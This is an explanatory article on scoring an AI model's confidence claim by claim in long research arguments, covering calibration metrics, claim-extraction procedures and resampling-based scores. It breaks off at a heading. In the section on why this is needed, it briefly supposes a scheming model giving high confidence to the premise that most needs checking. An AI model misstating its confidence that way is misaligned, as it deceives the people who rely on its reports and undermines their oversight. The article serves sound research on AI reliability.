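# Measuring an AI's confidence claim by claim in long research arguments

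## What claim-level confidence is and why research arguments need it

Claim-level confidence measures how sure an AI model is of each separate statement in a text it has written. The usual alternative is a single confidence figure for the whole text. The two are the same for a one-word answer ("Canberra", 95%), but they differ when a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes several pages in which reported results, citations and interpretations support a conclusion.

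Suppose a model writes a ten-page argument and gives its conclusion 70% confidence. The conclusion might rest on seven independent premises that are each 95% likely, since 0.95 to the seventh power is about 0.70. Or six of the premises might be certain and the seventh only 70% likely. The 70% figure doesn't distinguish between these cases, so a reader with one afternoon for checking can't tell whether to focus on a single uncertain premise or whether the doubt is spread evenly across all seven.

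### Why people want this for AI-written research

Most researchers who build claim-level methods want to catch hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported. People who work on AI safety have a further reason to want these methods. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026), by Redwood Research, an organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, is about deferring to AIs on safety, which means letting them do nearly all the work of building better-aligned successors, handle outside risks and make the strategic decisions. For that to go well, the AIs must not be scheming, or secretly working against the people who rely on them. They must also do good work on messy, conceptually confusing problems where feedback is poor or absent. Redwood Research mostly treats scheming as a separate problem and concentrates on the quality of the work.

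For some projects worth several years of human labour, Redwood Research expects that verification would take the relevant humans years, or at least many months, because checking such work is not much easier than doing it. The scenario involves thousands to hundreds of thousands of AI copies working for months, each at perhaps fifty times human speed, and nobody will read everything they produce. Redwood Research would want these AIs to be, among other things, well calibrated across many domains, if possible better than humans are.

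Redwood Research does not propose scoring claims one at a time, but the idea is a short inference from its argument. If human checking time is scarce, confidence scores that identify the doubtful steps would let people focus on those. This would be useful well before people defer to AI fully, while they still do part of the work themselves. But the inference also relies on Redwood's assumption that the model is not scheming, since a scheming model could assign high confidence to the premise that most needed checking.

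Claim-level confidence is most needed in research that people can check only by evaluating its arguments. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating the alignment research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods. He calls the rest "conceptual alignment research". In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) measured how well models handle that kind of reasoning, mainly by comparing models' ratings of arguments with an expert's. The best model they tested in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on a scale where random guessing gets 0 and they estimate the practical ceiling at about 91. A model with that score could still make bad steps that no experiment would expose.

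### Truth, internal confidence and stated confidence

An atomic claim is a short statement that makes one assertion, which a reader can judge true or false on its own. Many sentences in research are not atomic. For example, "The effect appeared in all four models and probably comes from the training data" contains a result and an interpretation, and a writer could reasonably be certain of the result but doubtful about the interpretation.

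Stated confidence is the certainty that a model expresses in its output, as a number or in words such as "probably". Internal confidence is an estimate that researchers can make from the probabilities the model assigns to its next words, from how far its repeated answers to one prompt agree, or from its hidden states, the vectors of numbers it computes while reading or writing. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) treats an answer as a set of claims c₁ to c_N. Each claim cᵢ has a confidence pᵢ between 0 and 1, and a separate label zᵢ that is 1 if an outside check finds the claim correct and 0 if it does not. The paper describes pᵢ as reflecting the model's "internal belief", but the model writes pᵢ as part of its answer, so it is a stated confidence and may or may not match anything inside the model.

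People easily confuse whether a claim is true, whether the model treats it as true, and whether the text shows readers how sure the model is. Suppose an AI-written report falsely states, "Doubling the training data removed the effect". If the model's answers split evenly when it was asked about this repeatedly, the writing is at least partly at fault, because the flat sentence hid signs of doubt. If all the answers agreed, the flat wording fairly matched what that measure could detect. Better wording would not have helped much, and somebody has to rerun the experiment. The opposite failure is less dramatic but still harmful. It occurs when a report hedges a true claim with "it is possible that", although the model gives every sign of being sure of it.

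Internal confidence also covers more than one quantity. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, illustrate this with a mathematics question put to a small open model. The model's sampled answers agree on a wrong result, so a measure based on agreement finds little uncertainty, but the model's hidden state lies near a direction associated with uncertainty. This single example shows that the measures can disagree, not how often they do. Liang and colleagues also distinguish uncertainty from confidence. They define uncertainty as the spread in the model's predictive state, which has no right answer to compare it with, and confidence as the model's belief that its prediction is correct, which can be checked against the facts.

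### Ranking and calibration

Confidence scores can be good in two largely independent ways. They can rank claims well, giving correct claims higher scores than wrong ones. They can also be well calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of the claims given 80% confidence are correct.

An invented example illustrates the difference. Three methods, A, B and C, each score the same ten claims, of which six are correct and four are wrong.

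| Claim | Outcome | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| 2 | correct | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 3 | correct | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 4 | correct | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 6 | correct | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 7 | correct | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
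| AUROC (higher is better) | | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Expected calibration error (lower is better) | | 0.345 | 0.034 | 0 |

The standard measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct claim gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Six correct and four wrong claims make 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong claim. Method A gives the correct claim a higher confidence in 22 of these pairs, so its AUROC is 22/24, or about 0.92. In the other two pairs, claim 5, which is wrong, gets a higher confidence than claims 6 and 7, which are correct. Method B ranks the claims in the same order as method A, so it has the same AUROC. Under method C every pair is a tie, which counts as half,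 so its AUROC is 0.5.

The Brier score is the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − zᵢ)²

For method A, the six correct claims together add only 0.01 to the sum, but each of the four wrong ones adds at least 0.81 because the method gave it at least 90% confidence. The sum is 3.40, and dividing by ten gives 0.34.

Expected calibration error groups claims into bins by confidence. It is the average gap between each bin's mean confidence and the share of its claims that are correct, weighted by each bin's share of all the claims. With five bins of width 0.2, all of method A's scores fall in the top bin. Their average is 0.945 and 60% of the claims are correct, so the error is 0.345. Method B's scores fall in three bins, with gaps of 0.04 (four claims), 0 (three claims) and 0.06 (three claims), so its error is 0.4 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.06 = 0.034.

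Method A ranks claims well but is badly calibrated. Rechecking its four lowest-scored claims would find three of the four errors, but none of its scores is below 90%, so a reader who takes them at face value will recheck nothing. Method C is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a reader find the weak step, which is also the problem with a single confidence figure for the whole text. Method C still gets a better Brier score than method A. The Brier score combines ranking and calibration, so it can hide which of the two is poor.

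Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor ranking. Method B rescales method A's scores without changing their order. This kind of rescaling cannot change AUROC, so it cannot fix a poor ranking. The rescaling here was chosen using the outcomes, which is not possible in practice. An evaluator must instead learn the adjustment from other claims whose truth is already known, and it may not carry over to new ones. Ranking is enough for deciding which claims to check first, but calculations with the scores, as in the example of seven premises at 95%, require calibration.

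Ten claims are far too few to establish calibration, which is a property of a method over many claims. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) typically uses more than a thousand responses per dataset, each with many claims. It also defines calibration separately for whole responses and for atomic claims, and the two can differ widely. Suppose an answer has two claims, a wrong one scored 0.9 and a correct one scored 0.1. The average confidence is 0.5 and half the claims are correct, so the response as a whole looks well calibrated even though both scores are highly misleading. Scores that rank larger units well also often fail to separate correct from incorrect atomic claims, according to *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026).

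### The steps in order

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that many existing methods share. It splits a response into units, gives each unit a score between 0 and 1, and combines the scores into one figure for the response. A user can then flag the units that score below a chosen threshold. A research argument needs two more steps, which are to convey the results to a reader and to test whether the scores can be trusted.

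Splitting comes first because everything later depends on it. A claim that still contains two assertions gets a score that properly belongs to neither.

Combining the confidence scores of individual claims is the step that differs most between a list of facts and an argument. A plain average, one of the options Bouchard and colleagues consider, is a reasonable summary for a list of facts. Now suppose an argument has nine claims at 0.95 and one at 0.30, and the last is a needed premise, meaning that the argument doesn't support its conclusion without it. The average is 0.885, even though the chance that the argument holds up is at most 0.30.

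Conveying means putting the scores into the text as numbers, or as hedges that readers will interpret as intended. Testing means comparing the scores with claims known to be true or false, using measures like those above. Each step also needs its own test, because a bad split or a bad rule for combining scores can make the final figure misleading just as easily as bad scores can.

### Where the approach came from

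Splitting text into claims began as a way to check facts, without confidence scores. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked language models for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Human annotators split each biography into atomic facts, and other annotators checked each fact against Wikipedia. A model's FActScore is the average share of its facts that the source supports. Sentences were too coarse a unit because ChatGPT's contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported facts.

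Methods for scoring confidence in the separate pieces followed, mostly in 2024, though *Atomic Calibration* lists an earlier one, LitCab, by Liu and colleagues, from 2023. According to Bouchard and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues drew several responses to the same prompt and tested whether each response entails a given sentence or claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the response is. Jiang and colleagues built a graph that links claims to the responses containing them. Farquhar and colleagues turned each claim back into a question and measured how much the model's answers varied. All three methods use agreement among a model's outputs as a sign that a claim is right.

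Min and colleagues deliberately chose biographies to test their score. The score assumes that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come close enough to meeting these assumptions, but research arguments fit them much less well. Researchers often disagree about whether an experiment supports an interpretation, a needed premise matters more than an aside, and published papers often contradict one another.

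Even in the biographies, facts were not fully independent. Annotators marked some as irrelevant because they depended on an earlier, unsupported fact. Precision also fell towards the end of the texts, and Min and colleagues think this is probably partly because earlier errors led to later ones. A wrong birthplace in a biography usually doesn't affect the list of films, but a wrong step near the start of a proof, or of a series of experiments that build on each other, can invalidate everything after it.

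## Splitting a research argument into claims

An invented paragraph, of the kind an AI model might write after an experiment, shows what splitting an argument involves:

> Fine-tuning on 2,000 corrected examples cut the model's sycophancy from 31% to 12% on our test set. Earlier work found the same. The drop held in a second model family. So the method probably removes the tendency rather than hiding it, and is ready to use on the next model.

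Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for instance by agreeing with their mistakes. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Here the examples are conversations in which honest answers have replaced sycophantic ones.

The first sentence reports a measurement, and one claim is enough for it. A splitter could break it into smaller claims, such as "The rate was 31% before fine-tuning", but a reader would check all of them against the same experiment log.

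The second sentence can't be understood on its own. "The same" could mean that earlier researchers also found a reduction, or that they found one of about the same size. The first reading is safer because the text supports it whichever the writer meant.

In the third sentence, "the drop" refers back to the first sentence, so the claim has to name the method and the test set again. The word "held" doesn't specify whether the second drop was as large, so the claim shouldn't say that it was.

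The last sentence contains an interpretation and a recommendation. "Probably" clearly applies to the interpretation, but the grammar suggests that it doesn't apply to the recommendation, so the recommendation is firmer than the interpretation that justifies it.

The argument also needs a claim that the paragraph doesn't state. It infers a tendency of the model from a score on a test set, which works only if the test set measures that tendency. If the test questions closely resemble the 2,000 training examples, the model could have learned to answer such questions honestly while still flattering users everywhere else. To find unstated premises like this, a reader can stop at each "so" and ask what else must be true for the earlier claims to support the next one. A reader could keep finding more, such as the recommendation's assumption that the fine-tuning does no other damage, but six claims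 are enough for this example.

| No. | Claim | Type | Hedge in the text | Rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fine-tuning on 2,000 corrected examples cut the model's sycophancy rate on the team's test set from 31% to 12%. | result | none | |
| 2 | Earlier studies also found that this kind of fine-tuning lowers sycophancy. | citation | none | |
| 3 | The same fine-tuning also lowered the sycophancy rate on the test set in a model from a second family. | result | none | |
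| 4 | The test set measures the model's general tendency towards sycophancy. | unstated premise | not in the text | |
| 5 | The method removes the tendency rather than hiding it. | interpretation | "probably" | 1 and 4 (needed), 2 and 3 (extra support) |
| 6 | The method is ready for use on the next model. | recommendation | none | 5 (needed) |

### How the main procedures work

The best-known automatic procedures come from fact-checking. For FActScore, Min and colleagues had InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, split each sentence into claims, which human annotators then revised. In SAFE, Wei and colleagues (2024) applied a similar method to topics beyond biography. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) criticised both and built VeriScore. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) introduced Claimify in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*. All four use a language model to process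 a text sentence by sentence, but they differ in which statements they keep, how they resolve words like "it" and "the same", and how finely they split.

FActScore extracts everything and keeps it. SAFE also extracts everything, but then runs a relevance check that, according to Song and colleagues, sometimes throws out checkable claims. VeriScore selects during extraction, with instructions to extract claims that describe a single event or state and to skip advice, fiction and opinion. Claimify selects before splitting sentences into claims. Its model drops each sentence, keeps it, or rewrites it so that only the checkable part remains. Claimify runs this step three times to guard against chance, and a sentence goes forward only if the model finds something checkable in at least two runs.

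*VeriFastScore* (2025) describes VeriScore as requiring that claims be verifiable against reliable external sources such as Wikipedia. The fall from 31% to 12% in the example would arguably fail this requirement until somebody publishes it, because only the team's own records could confirm it.

FActScore has no separate step for resolving references, and Song and colleagues found that it left claims such as "His notable film credits include The Game", which nobody can check without knowing who "he" is. SAFE repairs vague references in a second pass. VeriScore gives the model up to three sentences before the one it is splitting and one after, so that it can fill in names while splitting. Claimify has a model judge whether a group of readers would probably agree on what an ambiguous sentence means. If they would, the model rewrites the sentence to make that meaning explicit. If not, Claimify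 discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts. It usually puts inferred context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so a reader can see which words were added.

FActScore splits text into the smallest claims. One example in its prompt turns a clause about the astronaut Michael Collins into overlapping facts: he became an astronaut, he became one of the third group of astronauts, he became one of the third group selected by NASA, and so on. VeriScore keeps a statement together with its details, so "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." stays a single claim.

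Under these rules, FActScore and SAFE would split the first sentence of the sycophancy paragraph into several overlapping facts. VeriScore and Claimify would probably produce something close to claims 1 and 3. Claimify might drop "Earlier work found the same" as ambiguous, and both VeriScore and Claimify would probably drop most or all of the last sentence. None of the four has a step that would find the unstated premise.

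These procedures are still in use. *Only Say What You Know* (May 2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure of factuality, with GPT-5 in place of the original's GPT-4.

### How good the splits are

Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with VeriScore, SAFE and DnD, a procedure by Wanner and colleagues that splits a sentence and adds its context in one step. They used 396 Microsoft Copilot answers containing 6,490 sentences. SAFE uses FActScore's splitting prompt with some added instructions, but the comparison did not include FActScore itself.

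The three properties tested included entailment and coverage. Entailment requires each claim to follow from its source. Coverage requires the claims together to capture the checkable content of a sentence and leave out the rest. For the coverage test, a language model broke each sentence into pieces of information and labelled each as checkable or not. Recall is the share of checkable pieces that the claims capture, and precision is the share of captured pieces that are checkable.

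Third, a claim should keep its meaning when it stands alone. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "John Smith supports government regulations", taken from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. A fact-checker might find that Smith opposes healthcare regulation and call the claim false, even though the original sentence was true. So Metropolitansky and Larson wrote a second version of each claim with all the available context, searched for evidence on each version separately, and compared the verdicts.

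| Procedure | Claims extracted | Claims that follow from the source | Coverage: recall | Coverage: precision | Claims that keep their sense alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 7,475 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 98.6% | 78.3% |
| Claimify | 12,533 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 96.7% | 80.6% |
| SAFE | 24,185 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 81.7% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 29,036 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 81.2% | 78.4% |

(The last column uses evidence from Google. With Bing the figures are within about one percentage point of these.)

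Except with DnD, claims rarely contradict or go beyond their source. VeriScore is very selective and loses almost half of the checkable content. The last column is more worrying. With every procedure, around a fifth of the claims lose context that matters. For roughly 12% of claims, the missing context changes the verdict. For most of the others that lose context, both versions have support, but the evidence for the short version does not support the full one, so the fact-checker may have been reading about a different person with the same name.

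Claimify and this test have the same designers, and the same model, GPT-4o, both extracted the claims and judged them. The designers checked 80 sampled claims by hand and disagreed with the model's entailment decisions on five. A bigger problem for research arguments is that the coverage test rewards an extractor for discarding interpretations. The guidelines for the human annotators list "This implies that John Smith is a courageous person" as a sentence with no verifiable claim, and say that a sentence drawing a high-level conclusion from the preceding ones usually has none either. An extractor could therefore get full marks on the sycophancy paragraph while leaving out its conclusion.

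Song and colleagues ran a human comparison with a similar slant. They asked three raters to compare claim lists from VeriScore and SAFE and choose the one with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore is designed to produce. The raters preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgments. To save time and money, Song and colleagues also ran SAFE without its relevance check, which is meant to remove claims that are not worth checking.

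Later work has adopted the same standard. In *JointCQ*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to extract claims and write a search query for each. They filtered its training data by entailment, coverage and whether the claims made sense out of context. Their prompt for generating that data excluded subjective or ambiguous content, so the model learns to leave interpretations out.

### Extraction from scientific text

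Min and colleagues made a small early attempt to do this with scientific text, using ChatGPT's summaries of ten papers on language processing. Their automatic checker marked 73.6% of the facts as supported and human checkers marked 66.2%, but that comparison tests the checking more than the splitting. The splitting is hard to test because no reference set lists every atomic claim in a scientific text, as *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) points out.

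PaperTrail is an interface for asking a model questions about research papers. It splits both the model's answer and the papers into claims, then shows which claims in the answer match the papers and which relevant claims the answer leaves out. To split a paper, it gives Gemini 2.5 Pro one paragraph at a time, with ten sample claims. The prompt requires each claim to be atomic, faithful to the text, understandable on its own, checkable against evidence, and phrased as a statement rather than a question or a description of method.

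Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested the extractor on two substitutes for a proper reference set. In 50 biomedical abstracts where people had marked the sentences containing claims, it recovered 88% of the marked claims, and 63% of the claims it extracted matched a marked one (its precision). On 50 paragraphs with claims generated by an older model, it recovered 62% of the claims with a precision of 69%. The precision figures are probably too low, because annotators mark whole sentences while the extractor can split one into several claims, and because most of the unmatched claims from the abstracts were valid when the researchers inspected them.

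Verma, Lüking and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction*, consider only sentences that name a scientific entity, such as a task, a dataset or a method. They check whether each sentence makes a contestable and verifiable assertion about that entity. If it does, they record the claim as a subject, an object and a relation from a fixed list, for example "outperforms" or "generalizes-to". They also record whether the claim is the paper's own or reported from earlier work.

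One study drew 300 sentences from 50 papers on sentiment analysis. Of these, 294 were usable and 113 contained claims, which gave 199 records. Three annotators, all specialists in the field, agreed well on whether a sentence contained a claim (0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed less on what it claimed, with scores of 0.64 for the subject of the claim and 0.46 for the relation.

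Automatic extraction did about as well as the annotators at spotting claims. A majority vote of three open models reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.864, and a much smaller model trained on those votes reached 0.877. But the small model found 89% of the claims in results and later sections and only 62% of those in abstracts and conclusions, where papers usually put their main interpretations.

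Verma and colleagues also ran the small model on papers in which other researchers had marked the central claims. It picked out at least one supporting sentence for 62% of those claims. They then reviewed 50 of the sentences it had missed and found that only 6% were claims by their own definition. Most of the others stated a contribution ("we propose ...") or described a procedure, which the definition deliberately excludes. Excluding such sentences is reasonable for comparing results across papers, but it leaves gaps when judging an argument, since a paper's conclusion may depend on a procedure that doesn't work as described. In the sycophancy paragraph, "Earlier work found the same" names no entity, so this method would skip it.

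A list of claims also needs links to whatever supports them. *Can AI Validate Science?* (Javaji, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLAIM-BENCH, a benchmark for finding these links. Four PhD students marked claims and their evidence in 100 AI papers from 2024, which gave over 300 pairs. Six models then tried to find the same pairs. In one set-up they did everything in a single pass, and in another they extracted claims, then evidence, then conclusions. In a third they searched for each claim's evidence separately, which found the most links but took the longest.

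The best F1 scores were 0.59 for claims, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 0.47 for evidence, from GPT-4-Turbo. Those models are about two years old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The human results should stay relevant longer. When other annotators marked 30 of the papers again, their F1 agreement was 0.76 for claims, 0.66 for evidence and 0.62 for the links between them. The "rests on" column in the table of six claims depends on the same kind of judgment, so a second reader might well fill it in differently.

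Even a good split may not change what readers do with a text. Martin-Boyle and colleagues had 26 NASA researchers edit model-written drafts about four papers on Mars exploration, once with PaperTrail and once with ordinary source highlights. With PaperTrail, their trust in the model fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but they kept about as much of the draft as with the highlights and rated PaperTrail less usable. PaperTrail displayed matches with the sources but no confidence scores, so the study doesn't show how readers would respond to scores.

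### Where splitting goes wrong

An extractor that turns "The method probably removes the tendency" into "The method removes the tendency" makes the writer sound certain, and the second statement doesn't follow from the first. Attributions can disappear in the same way. In the coverage test, the language model that split up sentences reduced one about Einstein's recognition that light always travels at a constant speed to a statement about light, with no mention of Einstein. If a paragraph is full of phrases like "may" and "we suspect" but its claim list has none, that suggests the extractor dropped them.

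Leaving the hedge in the claim causes a different problem. A model's score of 95% for "The method *probably* removes the tendency" may mean only that the odds are almost certainly better than even. It is cleaner to score the unhedged claim and store the hedge in its own column, as the table does for claim 5, so that readers can compare the score with the writer's wording. The hedge should go back into the claim before any check for entailment.

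Splitting can also drop a claim's conditions, as an example in FActScore's own prompt shows. The source sentence describes Michael Collins as the back-up Command Module Pilot for the Gemini 7 mission, but one of the "facts" listed underneath is that he served as the Command Module Pilot for Gemini 7, which is false. In research, the details usually lost are the dataset, the model and the comparison. Without "on the team's test set", "Fine-tuning cut sycophancy from 31% to 12%" sounds like a statement about the model's behaviour in general, and nobody will think to ask about claim 4. A percentage with no stated setting is the warning sign. The remedy is the test Metropolitansky and Larson used, which is to write the claim with all its context and keep whatever could change the verdict.

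Links between claims are harder to preserve, because a list of separate statements doesn't naturally show them. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent that impeachment is for serious misconduct. Splitting the sentence into an event and a rule loses the claim that the event established the rule. Metropolitansky and Larson found a similar gap in a claim list that included "Music can stimulate the release of brain chemicals" and "Dopamine is a brain chemical". Both can be true even if music has no effect on dopamine.

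If a claim list doesn't record the connections a text makes with "so", "because" or "led to", every claim might get a high score even though the conclusion doesn't follow. Listing each claim's supporting claims fixes part of this. Writing out unstated premises fixes more, because a reader can then check the doubtful step. An automatic entailment check will reject such a premise, since the text never states it. If the premise is labelled as unstated, the checker can instead test whether the argument needs it.

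If interpretations have been discarded, the text's conclusion will be missing from the list of claims. Leaving them out makes some sense for fact-checking, because a search engine can't settle whether a method "removes the tendency". But claims 5 and 6 are the reason to read the sycophancy paragraph, and they are also the most likely to be wrong. For research, it is better to keep every statement the argument uses and record its type, because the type determines how to check it. A reviewer can check a result against the logs or by rerunning the experiment, and a citation by reading the cited paper. Checking an interpretation may require a new experiment or an expert's opinion.

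Finally, any score that averages over claims depends on how finely the procedure splits the argument. Suppose claims 5 and 6 of the example are wrong and the other four are right, so that 67% are correct. A finer split could divide claim 1 into four: the team fine-tuned the model, it used 2,000 corrected examples, the rate was 31% before, and the rate was 12% after. Seven of the nine claims would then be correct, or 78%, although the paragraph hasn't changed.

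Different procedures can extract very different numbers of claims from the same text. DnD extracted nearly four times as many claims as VeriScore from the same Copilot answers. Much of that gap comes from selection, since DnD found claims in 97% of the sentences and VeriScore in 40%. But DnD also split more finely, averaging 4.6 claims per sentence to VeriScore's 2.9 in the sentences where each found any. There is also no obviously correct level of detail. Even with biographies, human annotators split 18% of InstructGPT's facts further and merged 34% of them. Metropolitansky and Larson left atomicity out of their tests because splitting has no clear end point. For example, the claim that California banned plastic bags also contains the claim that California exists.

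Splitting too finely produces overlapping claims. SAFE, for example, lists separately that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum and that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world. Removing any claim that another one entails gets rid of most of the overlap. It also helps to stop splitting once a reader would check the parts together, as with the before and after rates in claim 1. Comparisons between texts or models need the same extraction procedure throughout. Ideally, they also report the number of claims next to each score, so that readers can see when a difference might come from the splitting.

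## Scoring claims by resampling and questioning the model

The table of six claims records how strongly the writer hedged each one, but not how sure the model is of it. The simplest ways to measure the model's confidence use only its own behaviour, without consulting outside sources. A researcher can request the same text again and check which claims reappear, turn each claim into a question for the model, read the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens in the claim, or ask it whether the claim is true. All of these except reading token probabilities work on any model that accepts prompts.

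### Agreement across fresh answers

The first method sends the original prompt to the model several more times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ. If y₁ to yₘ are the fresh answers, Bouchard and colleagues write the score of a claim c as

score(c) = (1/m) Σ η(yⱼ, c)

where η is a number between 0 and 1 for how well answer yⱼ supports the claim. It usually comes from a small model trained to compare two texts. That model outputs a probability pₑ that the first text entails the second, a probability p꜀ that the two contradict each other, and a remainder for "neither".

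There are several ways to turn these probabilities into η, and the choice matters a lot. Take claim 5 of the sycophancy paragraph, "The method removes the tendency rather than hiding it". Suppose the model writes up the same experiment five more times, with these invented results:

| Fresh write-up | pₑ | p꜀ |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Concludes that fine-tuning eliminated the tendency | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| 2. Concludes that the model has lost the tendency | 0.80 | 0.02 |
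| 3. Concludes that the model only learned to recognise test questions | 0.02 | 0.93 |
| 4. Reports the two rates and stops | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5. Discusses the cost of the fine-tuning | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Mean entailment, which uses pₑ itself as η, gives the claim 0.37. Non-contradiction, which uses 1 − p꜀, gives it 0.79. A third option, pₑ/(pₑ + p꜀), leaves out the "neither" probability and gives 0.58. So the claim looks either doubtful or fairly safe, depending on the rule. Most of the difference comes from write-ups 4 and 5, which don't address the claim and so lower its score under mean entailment but raise it under non-contradiction.

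*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* uses simpler versions that count answers. One divides the number of supporting answers by the total, which here gives 2/5, or 0.40. The other leaves out answers that don't address the claim, so it divides by the number of supporting and conflicting answers only and gives 2/3, or 0.67.

### Claims and answers as a graph

Jiang and colleagues' graph method also starts from fresh answers, but it splits each one into claims and merges the duplicates. It then links each claim to every answer that entails it. A claim's score is its centrality, meaning how well connected it is in the resulting network.

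The plainest measure of centrality is the number of lines a claim has. Divided by the number of answers, this is just agreement again, so the graph only adds something when the measure also uses the rest of the network. One such measure is closeness:

closeness(c) = (m + 2(n − 1)) / Σ d(c, v)

Here m is the number of answers, n is the number of distinct claims, and d(c, v) is the number of lines on the shortest path from claim c to v, which is an answer or another claim. The numerator is the smallest possible total distance, because a claim is at least one line away from every answer and at least two from every other claim.

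Suppose three answers contain three claims in total. P is in all three answers, Q is in the first two, and R is only in the third. P gets a closeness of 7/7, or 1. Q gets 7/11, or 0.64, and R gets 7/13, or 0.54, although only a third of the answers contain it. Another measure, PageRank, is the chance that a random walker is at the claim if the walker keeps following lines and occasionally jumps to a random point.

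### Turning a claim into a question

Farquhar and colleagues' method avoids the problem of silent answers by asking about the claim directly. A language model turns "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993" into "In which year did Jensen Huang found NVIDIA?", and the model under test answers that question several times. In Bouchard and colleagues' general version the score is

score(c) = (1/m) Σ η(a₀, aⱼ)

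where a₀ is the first answer to the question, a₁ to aₘ are the others, and η measures how far two answers agree. Farquhar and colleagues' own measure is semantic entropy. It groups answers that mean the same and computes −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. The result is 0 when all the answers agree, and it rises as they spread over more groups.

The formula compares the answers with one another but not with the claim. If the text has 1995 and the model answers 1993 every time, the false claim gets the highest possible score. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, fix this by first checking whether the model's new answer matches the claim. If it doesn't, the claim automatically counts as highly uncertain.

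A harder problem is that many atomic claims don't have a good question. Bouchard and colleagues give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor". "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several correct answers, since she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so varied answers don't mean the model is unsure. "Who worked as an actor?" has thousands of correct answers. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" has only one, but the question suggests it. It is easier to write a good question for the full sentence, which lists all five professions, than for any single claim in it. Questions about whole sentences also worked better than questions about single claims in most of their tests.

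Interpretations have the same problem. Claim 5 could become "What does the fine-tuning do to the model's tendency towards sycophancy?", but "reduces it", "removes it" and "replaces it with honest disagreement" could all be acceptable answers. "Does it remove the tendency or hide it?" is clearer, but then the researcher is asking the model directly whether the claim is true.

### Token probabilities

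A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Liang and colleagues give the probability of a whole text as the product of these:

p(y | x) = Π p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt and yₜ is the token at position t. The product shrinks with length. Five tokens at 0.9 each give 0.59 and twenty give 0.12, so researchers often average the logarithms of the probabilities instead.

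Probability also spreads over different wordings of the same thing, such as "10 cents" and "$0.10". Fadeeva and colleagues' claim-conditioned probability (2024) corrects for this. For each token of the claim, it looks at the most likely alternatives and computes

(probability of alternatives that keep the meaning) / (probability of alternatives that keep or contradict it)

It then multiplies the results over all the claim's tokens. Suppose the text reads "The team ran the test in March", and at the last word the model gave a probability of 0.5 to "March", 0.1 to "Mar.", 0.2 to "April" and 0.2 to "Berlin". The claim-conditioned probability of "March" is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, compared with a plain probability of 0.5. The 0.6 includes "Mar." because it means the same as "March", and the 0.8 leaves out "Berlin" because that word would have begun a statement about where the test took place, not when.

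These methods take little compute because they need no extra answers, but not every provider releases the probabilities they use. They can also mislead when a document repeats a result. Once "12%" has appeared in a results table, the model will give it a probability near 1 in the discussion because it is copying the figure, whether or not the result is true.

Bouchard and colleagues left token probabilities out of their claim-level comparison. For whole biographies, they measured the correlation between an answer's average token probability and its share of correct claims. The correlation was 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.47 for GPT-4o, but only 0.03 for each of two Gemini models. How well average token probability indicates accuracy may therefore depend on the model.

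### Asking the model outright

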